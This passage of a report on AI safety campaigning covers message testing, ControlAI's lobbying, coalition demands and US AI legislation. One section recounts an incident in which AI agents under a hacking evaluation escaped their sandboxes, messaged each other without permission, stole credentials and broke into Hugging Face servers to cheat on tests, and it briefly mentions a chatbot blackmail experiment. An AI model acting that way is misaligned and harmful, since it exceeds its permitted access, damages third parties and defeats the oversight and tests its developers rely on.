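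An AI coalition could copy the method by giving each message its own link, so that every signature can be traced to the message that prompted it. The link should appear as soon as people say they are willing to sign. A comparison group should see the same request without any argument, because a plain request may work as well as any frame. Each partner should also test the message on its own members and then ask them about the other partners' concerns. A safety group could then find out before the launch whether, for instance, a leaflet about biased software makes its supporters less worried about other issues.

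Message tests should survey the same people again some weeks later, because a vote or contract deadline seldom falls on the day people read a leaflet. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their respondents about two months after the first survey, they found no remaining difference in policy preferences between those who had read the pessimistic statement and those who had read nothing. Events in between, including the election of Donald Trump and the collapse of the German government, might have outweighed even a stronger message, but most campaigns also have to work during eventful months.

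## Raising catastrophic risk after present harms

Extinction moved people least in both the American ranking and the British trial, which is a problem for groups that exist to prevent it. Many campaigners suggest beginning with harms people already know, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children, and bringing up catastrophe once they are listening. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says his main concern is existential risk, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, calls jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" of a disease, which is unaccountable billionaires concentrating power. He says people feel the symptoms now, but "it doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

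The proposal has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, anger about present harms makes AI a bigger political issue, and politicians respond with laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, without anyone having to change their mind about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue partly along these lines, citing the civil rights, climate action and gun rights movements, which influenced policy by making the public care.

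The ambitious version of this strategy aims to get people who worry about jobs to worry about catastrophe too, and then to support rules that only the danger of catastrophe could justify. This assumes that concern about one harm carries over to the other. It might, because a speaker who is right about the harm a chatbot does earns some trust, and because the same companies are responsible. But it might not, because an office worker who thinks her employer replaced her colleagues with useless software has little reason to fear what that software will become.

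Even people who believe AI is dangerous may not act on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did. So about a third of those who ranked AI high thought extinction likely, hardly more than among voters in general, though rounding makes this a crude estimate.

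*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the small turnout at PauseAI's London march with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison doesn't show whether concern about present harms leads to concern about extinction risk, because the Pennsylvania signatories stopped the data centre without having to think about extinction.

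### Two scripts for conservatives and liberals

The most direct evidence comes from the dial tests that Engagious ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. The firm expected that a speaker would first have to address people's current worries, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk, and only then ask for regulation. It now recommends this order:

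1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI as a threat by itself.
4. Rules: government tests of AI systems, incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

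To make the future problems believable, the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer treated the future problems as far-fetched.

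This supports the proposal less than it seems to. If the July script opened with present harms, as the firm's plan implies, conservatives heard about jobs and children first and still did not believe the warnings. Hearing about an event seems to have persuaded them in August, but everyone who heard about it had already heard about the present harms, so mentioning it first might have worked just as well.

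Besides the incident, the script also changed between the rounds. Engagious dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users did not think it applied to them, and replaced it with "dehumanizing". The new script admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and participants began naming films such as *2001* and *I, Robot*. The firm did not assign people to scripts at random, and it did not publish the number of participants or who paid for the work. Two rounds of focus groups probably involved no more than about a hundred people. Engagious tests messages for clients, and this client presumably favours regulation, since the firm calls one script "pro-safety" and the opposing one a collection of weak arguments.

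Participants in July supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This favours the modest version and makes the ambitious one less necessary, at least for rules this mild. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some men feared that China would not restrain itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

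### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was, but suspected that an attacker had either jailbroken a commercial model or used an unrestricted model. It had found no tampering with public models and datasets.

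OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and explained more fully on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had been testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from the internet in "sandboxes", virtual computers whose programs should not be able to affect anything outside. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

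Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exploited flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not allowed. On 10 July one agent collected Hugging Face login credentials left exposed online. Over the next few days agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtain some private data, in search of answers to the test. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized". Many already had the correct answer but carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it.

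People also made mistakes. An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published its account.

Engagious summarises the story it told as a model escaping its sandbox, hacking others and engaging in deception. OpenAI's account supports the escape and the hacking, but deception is more doubtful. The four patterns of misbehaviour OpenAI lists are cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and adopting other agents' goals. Hugging Face did mention "decoy activity" in the attack, so "deception" has some basis, but a careful campaigner would say "cheating".

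The incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents and that the agents can then do harm nobody ordered, but not that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. A speaker who goes on to warn of human extinction still has to explain why more capable systems would cause harm on that scale.

Audiences could also draw opposite policy conclusions from the same incident, favouring either licences for a few developers or broad access to AI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no company could solve AI safety in secret and that defenders everywhere need "broad access to AI", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When his staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests because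 they contained real attack code, so they switched to a model that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, but it does count against proposals to restrict open ones.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

Some evidence suggests that campaigners can raise catastrophic risk directly, without discussing present harms first. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

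The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That sounds dramatic, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range. The average rose by 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
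|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' results are the most encouraging for a campaign, but there were only 15 newcomers, plus one person who had heard nothing at all. Everyone had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and anyone who disliked the talk had less reason to fill in the second one. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was one of the researchers.

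A smaller online test, reported by Wilson on the Effective Altruism Forum, points the same way. People spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned. This figure is probably too high, because asking people whether they have become more concerned invites them to say yes.

Conservatives in the July dial tests also heard about catastrophe and were not persuaded. The Harvard audience had sought out the speaker and had 45 minutes to hear objections and answers. A message that persuades people under those conditions may not persuade them in a leaflet.

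### Legislators

British parliamentarians have responded better to warnings of extinction than the public has. ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, has been briefing them on the risk since late 2024, "without mincing words", according to a review of its first year (ControlAI, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three staff started with no contacts in Parliament and had collected 125 signatures on a statement about superintelligence by 5 May 2026. Members of the two Houses at Westminster provided 93 of these, roughly one member in fifteen, and members of the devolved legislatures provided 32. In August, ControlAI still gave the British total as "over 125" on its web page *Superintelligent AI*, and claimed more than 30 supporters among Canadian lawmakers.

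About half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. That rate excludes those who never answered the invitation. The post's writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI and was founded partly by ControlAI staff. They also conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding, so their praise should be discounted somewhat. The signatures are easier to trust because ControlAI publishes the names.

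It is less clear whether the signatures show that extinction works as a message. The text in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* attributes the concern about extinction to Nobel laureates, scientists and the heads of AI companies. The only danger it asserts directly is that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and calls for the government to keep an existing promise to regulate. A member of the House of Lords could sign it while doubting that AI will cause human extinction.

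Still, the statement opens with the kind of authority that failed in July. American conservatives were unmoved by warnings from company leaders, while British Conservatives such as Sir John Whittingdale and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, signed this statement, which cites such warnings. The difference may have more to do with the situation than the people. Legislators can question whoever briefs them, can act on the danger, and regard national security as part of their job. Benford found that stressing a threat's severity made disarmament activists feel powerless, which should matter less to people who make laws.

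Fewer have supported a stronger demand, a ban on superintelligence. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that would impose one, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). ControlAI drafted the bill and Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. The government called it the wrong approach. Bills that individual members introduce very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

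On 30 November Burnham did adopt much of the language. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants international agreement on safeguards but did not propose a ban. ControlAI may have influenced him, since it had briefed his office's staff or their predecessors, but Burnham credited his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools seemed to have made possible. This suggests that real incidents help persuade prime ministers too.

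### Paid videos

ControlAI has also taken its message straight to the public, largely through other creators' videos. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the group said its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The titles, such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", do not start with present harms.

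Those figures count views, and nobody has published what the viewers thought afterwards. Hank Green, the star of *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". He says he wants to show viewers a range of opinions, which is a respectable reason to take the sponsorship, but his own doubts show how little a campaign can learn about belief from a million views. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail, and it flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

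ControlAI uses its mailing list to turn public attention into emails that legislators notice. Its British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. According to the post on its outreach, these led to five to ten signatures. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature.

### Objections from AI safety

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that a popular movement would help AI safety. He told Transformer that a campaign that tries to address everyone's worries will end up dropping existential risk, and that popular causes such as data centre moratoriums and child safety laws are not necessarily good policy. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

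Some safety researchers go further and believe that only drastic measures would help much, such as an international pause or strict limits on who may own advanced chips. They think anger about electricity bills will not lead any politician to adopt such measures. Voters and officials would first have to understand that companies are trying to build something far more capable than people, and listeners already tend to picture a slightly better chatbot. On this view, spending half an hour on present harms first makes that misunderstanding worse.

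McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organised groups who turn up will shape the result. Extinction already ranks last with the public, so the safety camp would lose little by joining a longer list of concerns. This is a good reply to Leicht, whose inside route has its own record of rescinded orders and weakened laws. It does not answer the researchers who want drastic measures, because a place on the list is not enough if those measures depend on people believing in the danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* compared political allies to astronomers and UFO enthusiasts, who both want better telescopes. The comparison works only if the allies need nothing beyond the policies they both support.

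The other objection is that people may feel tricked. Sherman's phrase "side roads" suggests leading people somewhere without telling them the destination. The Engagious script, for example, opens with jobs, children and privacy, but none of its six rules protects a job or a child's privacy, and only the rule on data centres clearly addresses a complaint from the opening. A union organiser who read the script would fairly conclude that it uses her members' fears to win support for someone else's programme.

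Campaigners can reduce this problem by saying which risk they mean at each point. A speaker might describe what AI is doing now, then what happened in July, and then what she fears next, adding that it has not happened and that experts disagree about it. The August script did some of this. It separated present, emerging and future problems and admitted how the future ones sounded, which does not seem to have hurt. She should also avoid phrases like "unsafe AI", which can mean a biased hiring program to one listener and a machine that escapes control to another. If she mainly fears extinction, she should say so before anyone else does. These changes in wording give the organiser's members nothing, so the list of rules also has to include one about jobs.

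### An experiment that would settle the question

Hoes and Gilardi gave each participant headlines of only one kind, so nobody read about present harms and then about catastrophe. A test of carry-over needs to vary the opening and the evidence separately, assigning people at random to one of six texts:

| | No mention of catastrophe | Warnings from company leaders | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
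| Opens with present harms | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Opens with a neutral text about AI, equally long | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If concern carries over by itself, people who read text 1 should worry more about catastrophe than people who read text 4. The campaigners' proposal depends instead on comparing texts 3 and 6. If text 3 does better, the opening is worth including. If they do equally well, the incident is producing the effect and a campaign can begin with it. The researchers should also compare conservatives with liberals, since the July warnings divided them.

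If researchers use a petition to measure action, it should ask for a rule that matters mainly if catastrophe is possible, such as a conditional ban on superintelligence. A petition for incident reports could attract people worried about either present harms or catastrophe, so it would not separate the two concerns. A follow-up survey could ask whether participants thought the text was honest. The researchers could also tell half of each group at the start that the sponsor mainly fears extinction, to test whether disclosing this reduces support.

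The experiment would need 7,500 people, or 1,250 per text, to detect a rise in signing from 25 to 30 per cent. Battiston and colleagues surveyed more people than that in 2024.

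## Turning a shared frame into demands

"Human control" fits dozens of possible laws, so partners who share that frame still have to choose which ones to ask for.

Coalition members can support the same law for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a rule and leave the principle behind it open. For example, a statute could require serious accidents with AI to be reported without including any of the reasons people support it. Reporting would serve injured people, those watching for early signs of catastrophe, and a nurses' union that wants to know what went wrong with a program at another hospital before its own buys it.

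Coalition partners can start by rewriting the remedies in each partner's frame as rules that state who must do what, and by when. "Accountability" drops out at this stage because it doesn't specify an action. Each partner then gives its own reason for wanting a rule and says what it would lose. If a partner can only repeat another's reason, its members probably won't defend the rule under pressure from lobbyists. Finally, to test how easily the rule could be weakened, someone should play a politician who wants to praise it without changing anything, and see how few words he has to alter. American campaigners against nuclear weapons faced several such politicians in the early 1980s.

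### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote a short *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. Peace groups were then fighting particular weapons, such as the MX missile and the B-1 bomber. Forsberg offered them a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The groups whose quarrels Benford recorded could support this demand without first agreeing on whether capitalism or runaway technology was to blame.

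That November, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts backed the freeze, and so did most of the towns there that chose Reagan. On 12 June 1982, between 700,000 and a million people, by most estimates, rallied in New York's Central Park. By the end of that autumn, ten states had voted on the freeze and all but Arizona had approved it. These ballots only asked officials to negotiate, so nobody had to give anything up if they passed.

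Congress was harder to persuade. In August 1982 the House of Representatives chose a weaker substitute for a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. On 4 May 1983 it passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, but only after adding a clause that would cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable period. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX missile, with some members supporting both measures, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze by 58 to 40.

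Officials had meanwhile begun using the word "freeze" themselves. In 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons at equal and sharply reduced levels, and Reagan endorsed it. Neither side had reached such levels, so the United States could go on building until both had. Campaigners could call this a fraud, but they now had to explain the difference between two freezes, when the main appeal of a single demand is that it needs no explaining. The campaign still had some effect on what politicians felt obliged to offer. Reagan's government opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, though historians disagree about how much the movement contributed.

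AI campaigners should also expect others to adopt their language without their demands. In November, Burnham adopted the language of human control but left out the ban that ControlAI wanted. A demand for a pause "until AI is safe" would be even easier to take over, because a company can announce that its AI is safe. It would be harder to take over if it included a date and named a body independent of the companies to decide whether AI is safe.

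### SB 1047 and what replaced it

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which works on incomes and monopoly power.

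SB 1047 had an unusual mix of supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk backed it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, in support, and more than 120 actors, directors and other entertainers signed a separate letter. SAG-AFTRA did not need the bill to protect its members' faces and voices, because Newsom had signed two bills on digital replicas in mid-September, while he was still deciding on SB 1047. The bill also placed no burden on actors. SAG-AFTRA's support therefore shows that a union will endorse a safety measure that places no burden on its members, but it doesn't show how hard a union would fight for such a measure.

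OpenAI, Google, Meta and many venture capitalists opposed the bill. So did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Wiener accepted amendments that dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

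Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than their use, and that a small model making decisions about someone's health or job could also be dangerous. Many people in AI ethics would agree. A governor under pressure from technology companies could therefore use an AI ethics argument to reject the safety camp's bill, which had given the ethics camp little reason to object to the veto.

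Newsom signed a narrower version, Wiener's SB 53, on 29 September 2025, after an expert group he had appointed, co-led by Li, recommended transparency and incident reporting. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers but does not require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. As in New Jersey in the 1980s, campaigners won disclosure but not the power to intervene.

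Labour did worse. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which the California Labor Federation had sponsored. It would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems and put a person in charge of dismissals. In 2026 he issued an executive order on AI and jobs, but unions said studying the effect on workers was not enough, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). A safety campaign that wants union support next time could reasonably ask what it did to support the vetoed bill.

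### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, quotes its wording, under which no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models". The clause had no exception for the laws that particular coalition partners favoured, so almost every partner stood to lose one.

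Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, gathered more than 140 organisations against the AI preemption measure (*Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*, 2025). In a letter of the same date, published by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), civil-rights and consumer groups warned of both discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks", combining the complaints of the AI ethics and AI safety camps in one sentence. On 18 June a group of unions wrote to the Senate that the clause would take away communities' ability to protect workers (the letter is on the AFL-CIO's website). Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and Steve Bannon also objected.

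In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year version but abandoned the deal the next day. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the agreement, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. A better measure of the coalition is that Republicans with different worries, about children, musicians or states' rights, would not vote for the moratorium.

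Congress has faced the same question repeatedly since. In November 2025 lawmakers considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and the AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to the House to oppose it on behalf of its 64 unions and nearly 15 million members. Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and other House members sent a letter opposing both preemption and a planned executive order. Another labour letter appeared on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), an advocacy group that works mainly on AI safety. The defence bill passed without the clause, but in December President Trump signed the order, which directs federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

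In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which critics say would have stopped states from regulating AI. Demand Progress's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists the Service Employees International Union, consumer groups and the Center for Biological Diversity among the objectors. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, thinks such attempts keep failing because many members of both parties recognise AI's dangers. That is probably part of the reason, but some members simply dislike Washington overruling their state.

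The case for a national rule is serious. *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, which defends an industry-friendly letter, argues that AI systems cross state lines, that conflicting laws leave nobody sure who is responsible, and that Congress has often temporarily suspended state rules while designing its own. Someone who fears catastrophe could find this tempting if the national rule were strict enough, since one good regulator may be more useful than fifty uneven ones. But a union whose only protections are state laws would lose out. An opponent could therefore try to split the coalition by offering a strict national rule in exchange for overriding state laws.

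### Why blocking a law is easier than writing one

Partners can unite to block a proposal even if each dislikes a different clause, as long as they agree that it is worse than what they have. Writing a law is harder because they have to settle on one text, and any partner may object to any clause.

A rough calculation shows how quickly agreement becomes harder as a demand gains clauses. Suppose that each of three groups has a one in five chance of finding any given clause unacceptable, independently of the others. All three accept a one-clause demand about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). They accept every clause of a ten-clause bill about once in 800 times (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012), and the chance that each group finds something in it to oppose is about 71 per cent ((1 − 0.8¹⁰)³). Real groups put up with clauses they dislike and trade one for another, so agreeing on a law is easier than this suggests.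 The calculation still shows the appeal of a single demand like the freeze, though a group that makes only one demand leaves others to write the rest of the law.

The People's Action Plan of July 2025 fits the pattern. Privacy advocates, unions and others called for it to counter the Trump administration's plan for AI. The AI Now Institute lists itself, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Writers Guild of America East among the signatories, so AI ethics groups and organised labour stood together publicly within weeks of the Senate vote. They united against the administration's plan, and issued a call for an alternative rather than a bill.

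When groups do write down what a law must contain, they tend to do it separately. On 16 September 2026 ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that any federal framework must meet three conditions: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent testing before companies deploy a model, even internally, and no override of stronger state laws. The signers included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. No union signed, although ARI had published the unions' letter on preemption nine months earlier. The signers called their demands a minimum, and none concerned work.

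Labour's own text was an April letter in which forty organisations asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. EPI published the letter, which covered discrimination, privacy and employers' power. In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union House members, had asked for protection against harmful AI at work, copyright protection and opposition to preemption.

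Signature counts are a crude comparison, because some organisers try harder than others and the September letter covered only the most advanced models. Still, several groups were willing to sign letters opposing preemption alongside almost anyone, and preemption is the only subject on which the safety letter and the labour letters made the same request.

### Demands in the 2026 campaign

Campaigners also avoided writing a law by making demands of candidates. In April, Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, and its allies asked Democrats in Congress to refuse help from Leading the Future, the AI industry's main election fund. They cited rising costs, harm to children, threatened jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, none of which required a position on any AI bill. Because a candidate either takes the money or doesn't, this demand is also very hard to reword.

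On 7 October Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). That morning the Guardrails Alliance, a political fund, announced $1.2 million of advertising against two Republicans and a Democrat whom the industry fund had backed (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The Alliance describes itself as a big tent of union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers and progressives, and promises to support candidates who will pass "meaningful AI safety rules" (Guardrails Alliance, *Who we are*).

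The threat is clear, but "guardrails" has the same weakness as "freeze". An elected candidate could vote for a law that only requires companies to publish reports and say she had kept her word. A union member in the coalition could find that the rules cover model testing and not dismissals. The Working Families Party, a left-wing party with union roots, was more specific. According to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026), it responded to fear of unemployment with a plan modelled on the public jobs programmes of the Great Depression, and more than two dozen Democratic candidates and representatives backed its proposals. Labour can explain this demand on a doorstep, although the plan does nothing about the technology.

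Bernie Sanders tried to combine every partner's demands in one bill, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. It would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI, share its gains with workers, and prevent higher power bills and environmental damage. But the building trades, whose members depend on new projects for work, oppose the halt more firmly than anything else in the bill.

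Three other proposals deal with the most capable models. Transformer compared them in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they require:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it falls short of the first condition in ARI's letter.
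- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would start only after 18 months.

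Trahan had co-sponsored the preemption bill in June, but by December she had her own bill, which left stronger state laws alone. The groups that protested in June may have helped change her mind. They had less success getting their own concerns into her bill or the other two, which deal with dangerous models and leave the workplace mostly to the states.

### The bill at Hakeem Jeffries's office

On 30 November 2026 protesters dressed in black blocked the entrance to the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who was about to become Speaker. Police arrested 23 of them. The protesters' release, *23 Arrested in Somber Civil Disobedience Urging Hakeem Jeffries to Stop BAAJA*, also calls the legislation "the Data Center Development Bill". CBS News' *23 arrested at protest outside Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' Brooklyn office* (2026) describes it as a bill to speed up energy infrastructure.

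The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) limits the scope of the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve it, and speeds up the reviews that remain, according to *Construction groups applaud passage of bipartisan permitting act* (Phillips, 2026). Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to sue over an energy project instead of five years. The law covers power lines, pipelines, nuclear plants and public transport as well as the electricity supply that data centres need.

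The BAAJA bill also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they cause (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Citing a report by the power consultancy Grid Strategies, the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat who helped to write the bill, said data centres could have to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old policy.

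Most of the opponents were environmental groups. The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation objected to the bill's limits on lawsuits and to its weaker reviews, and Oil Change International called it a giveaway to the data centre industry. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada voted no because of changes to the historic preservation law that tribes opposed. New York Communities for Change, which organised the protest in Brooklyn, linked data centres to immigration detention camps and gas pipelines in its call to supporters, *Stop the Dirty Deal, Rep. Jeffries!* (2026). ABC News reported in *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape* (2026) that climate groups disagreed with each other, since the law should also help wind and solar power reach the grid.

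Opponents chose to emphasise data centres deliberately. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites a leaked transcript in which they planned this within hours of the bill's release. The choice was sensible, because 71 per cent of Americans in Heatmap's poll would oppose a data centre near their home. But Heatmap's reporters also concluded that the bill would give the industry some help, contrary to some supporters' claims, without being an unqualified gift. Calling the whole law a data centre bill therefore made campaigners easy to correct, and supporters could reply that they were the ones making the companies pay. This repeated the Jackson–Warner manoeuvre of adopting the complaint about household bills, the one most likely to win over a typical voter, while leaving out the demand to stop building.

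The Laborers' union, which has about 540,000 members, urged the House to pass the permitting bill (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Laborers' union urges House to pass Senate-approved permitting bill*, 2026). The Boilermakers Union (2026) welcomed its passage because slow permits had left skilled workers waiting for jobs. The Laborers and the Sierra Club were on opposite sides, as they had been over Keystone XL nearly 15 years earlier. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour. The House passed it on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

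Blocking a bill is harder when some people stand to gain from it. The 2025 moratorium took something from every group and offered nothing in return, whereas the permitting law offered work to one group and lower bills to the public. A coalition trying to stop a bill therefore has to ask who would gain from it, as it would for a bill of its own.

### Five demands compared

The table applies this test to five demands that AI campaigners often discuss, and it separates the building trades from other unions. Each mark rests on a public statement, most of them mentioned earlier. The AFL-CIO's principles, which are relevant to worker consultation, call for stronger collective bargaining rights and safeguards against harmful uses of AI, according to Gila Herald's *Bipartisan lawmakers urge the Trump Administration to adopt AFL-CIO's worker-centered AI principles*.

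Indifference is the hardest mark to justify, because organisations rarely say they don't care. A group gets this mark if it has set out what it wants without mentioning the measure. That is weak evidence for the building trades, whose statements are mostly about permits and jobs. A leader asked directly about testing might well support it.

| Demand | AI safety | AI ethics | Unions outside construction | Building trades |
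|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Support: ARI's letter | Support, especially for bias: the White House *Blueprint* | Support: SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 | Indifferent: Boilermakers Union asks for permits and jobs |
| Incident reporting | Support: sponsors of SB 1047 | Support in principle: DAIR's call for transparency | Support: SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 | Indifferent: as above |
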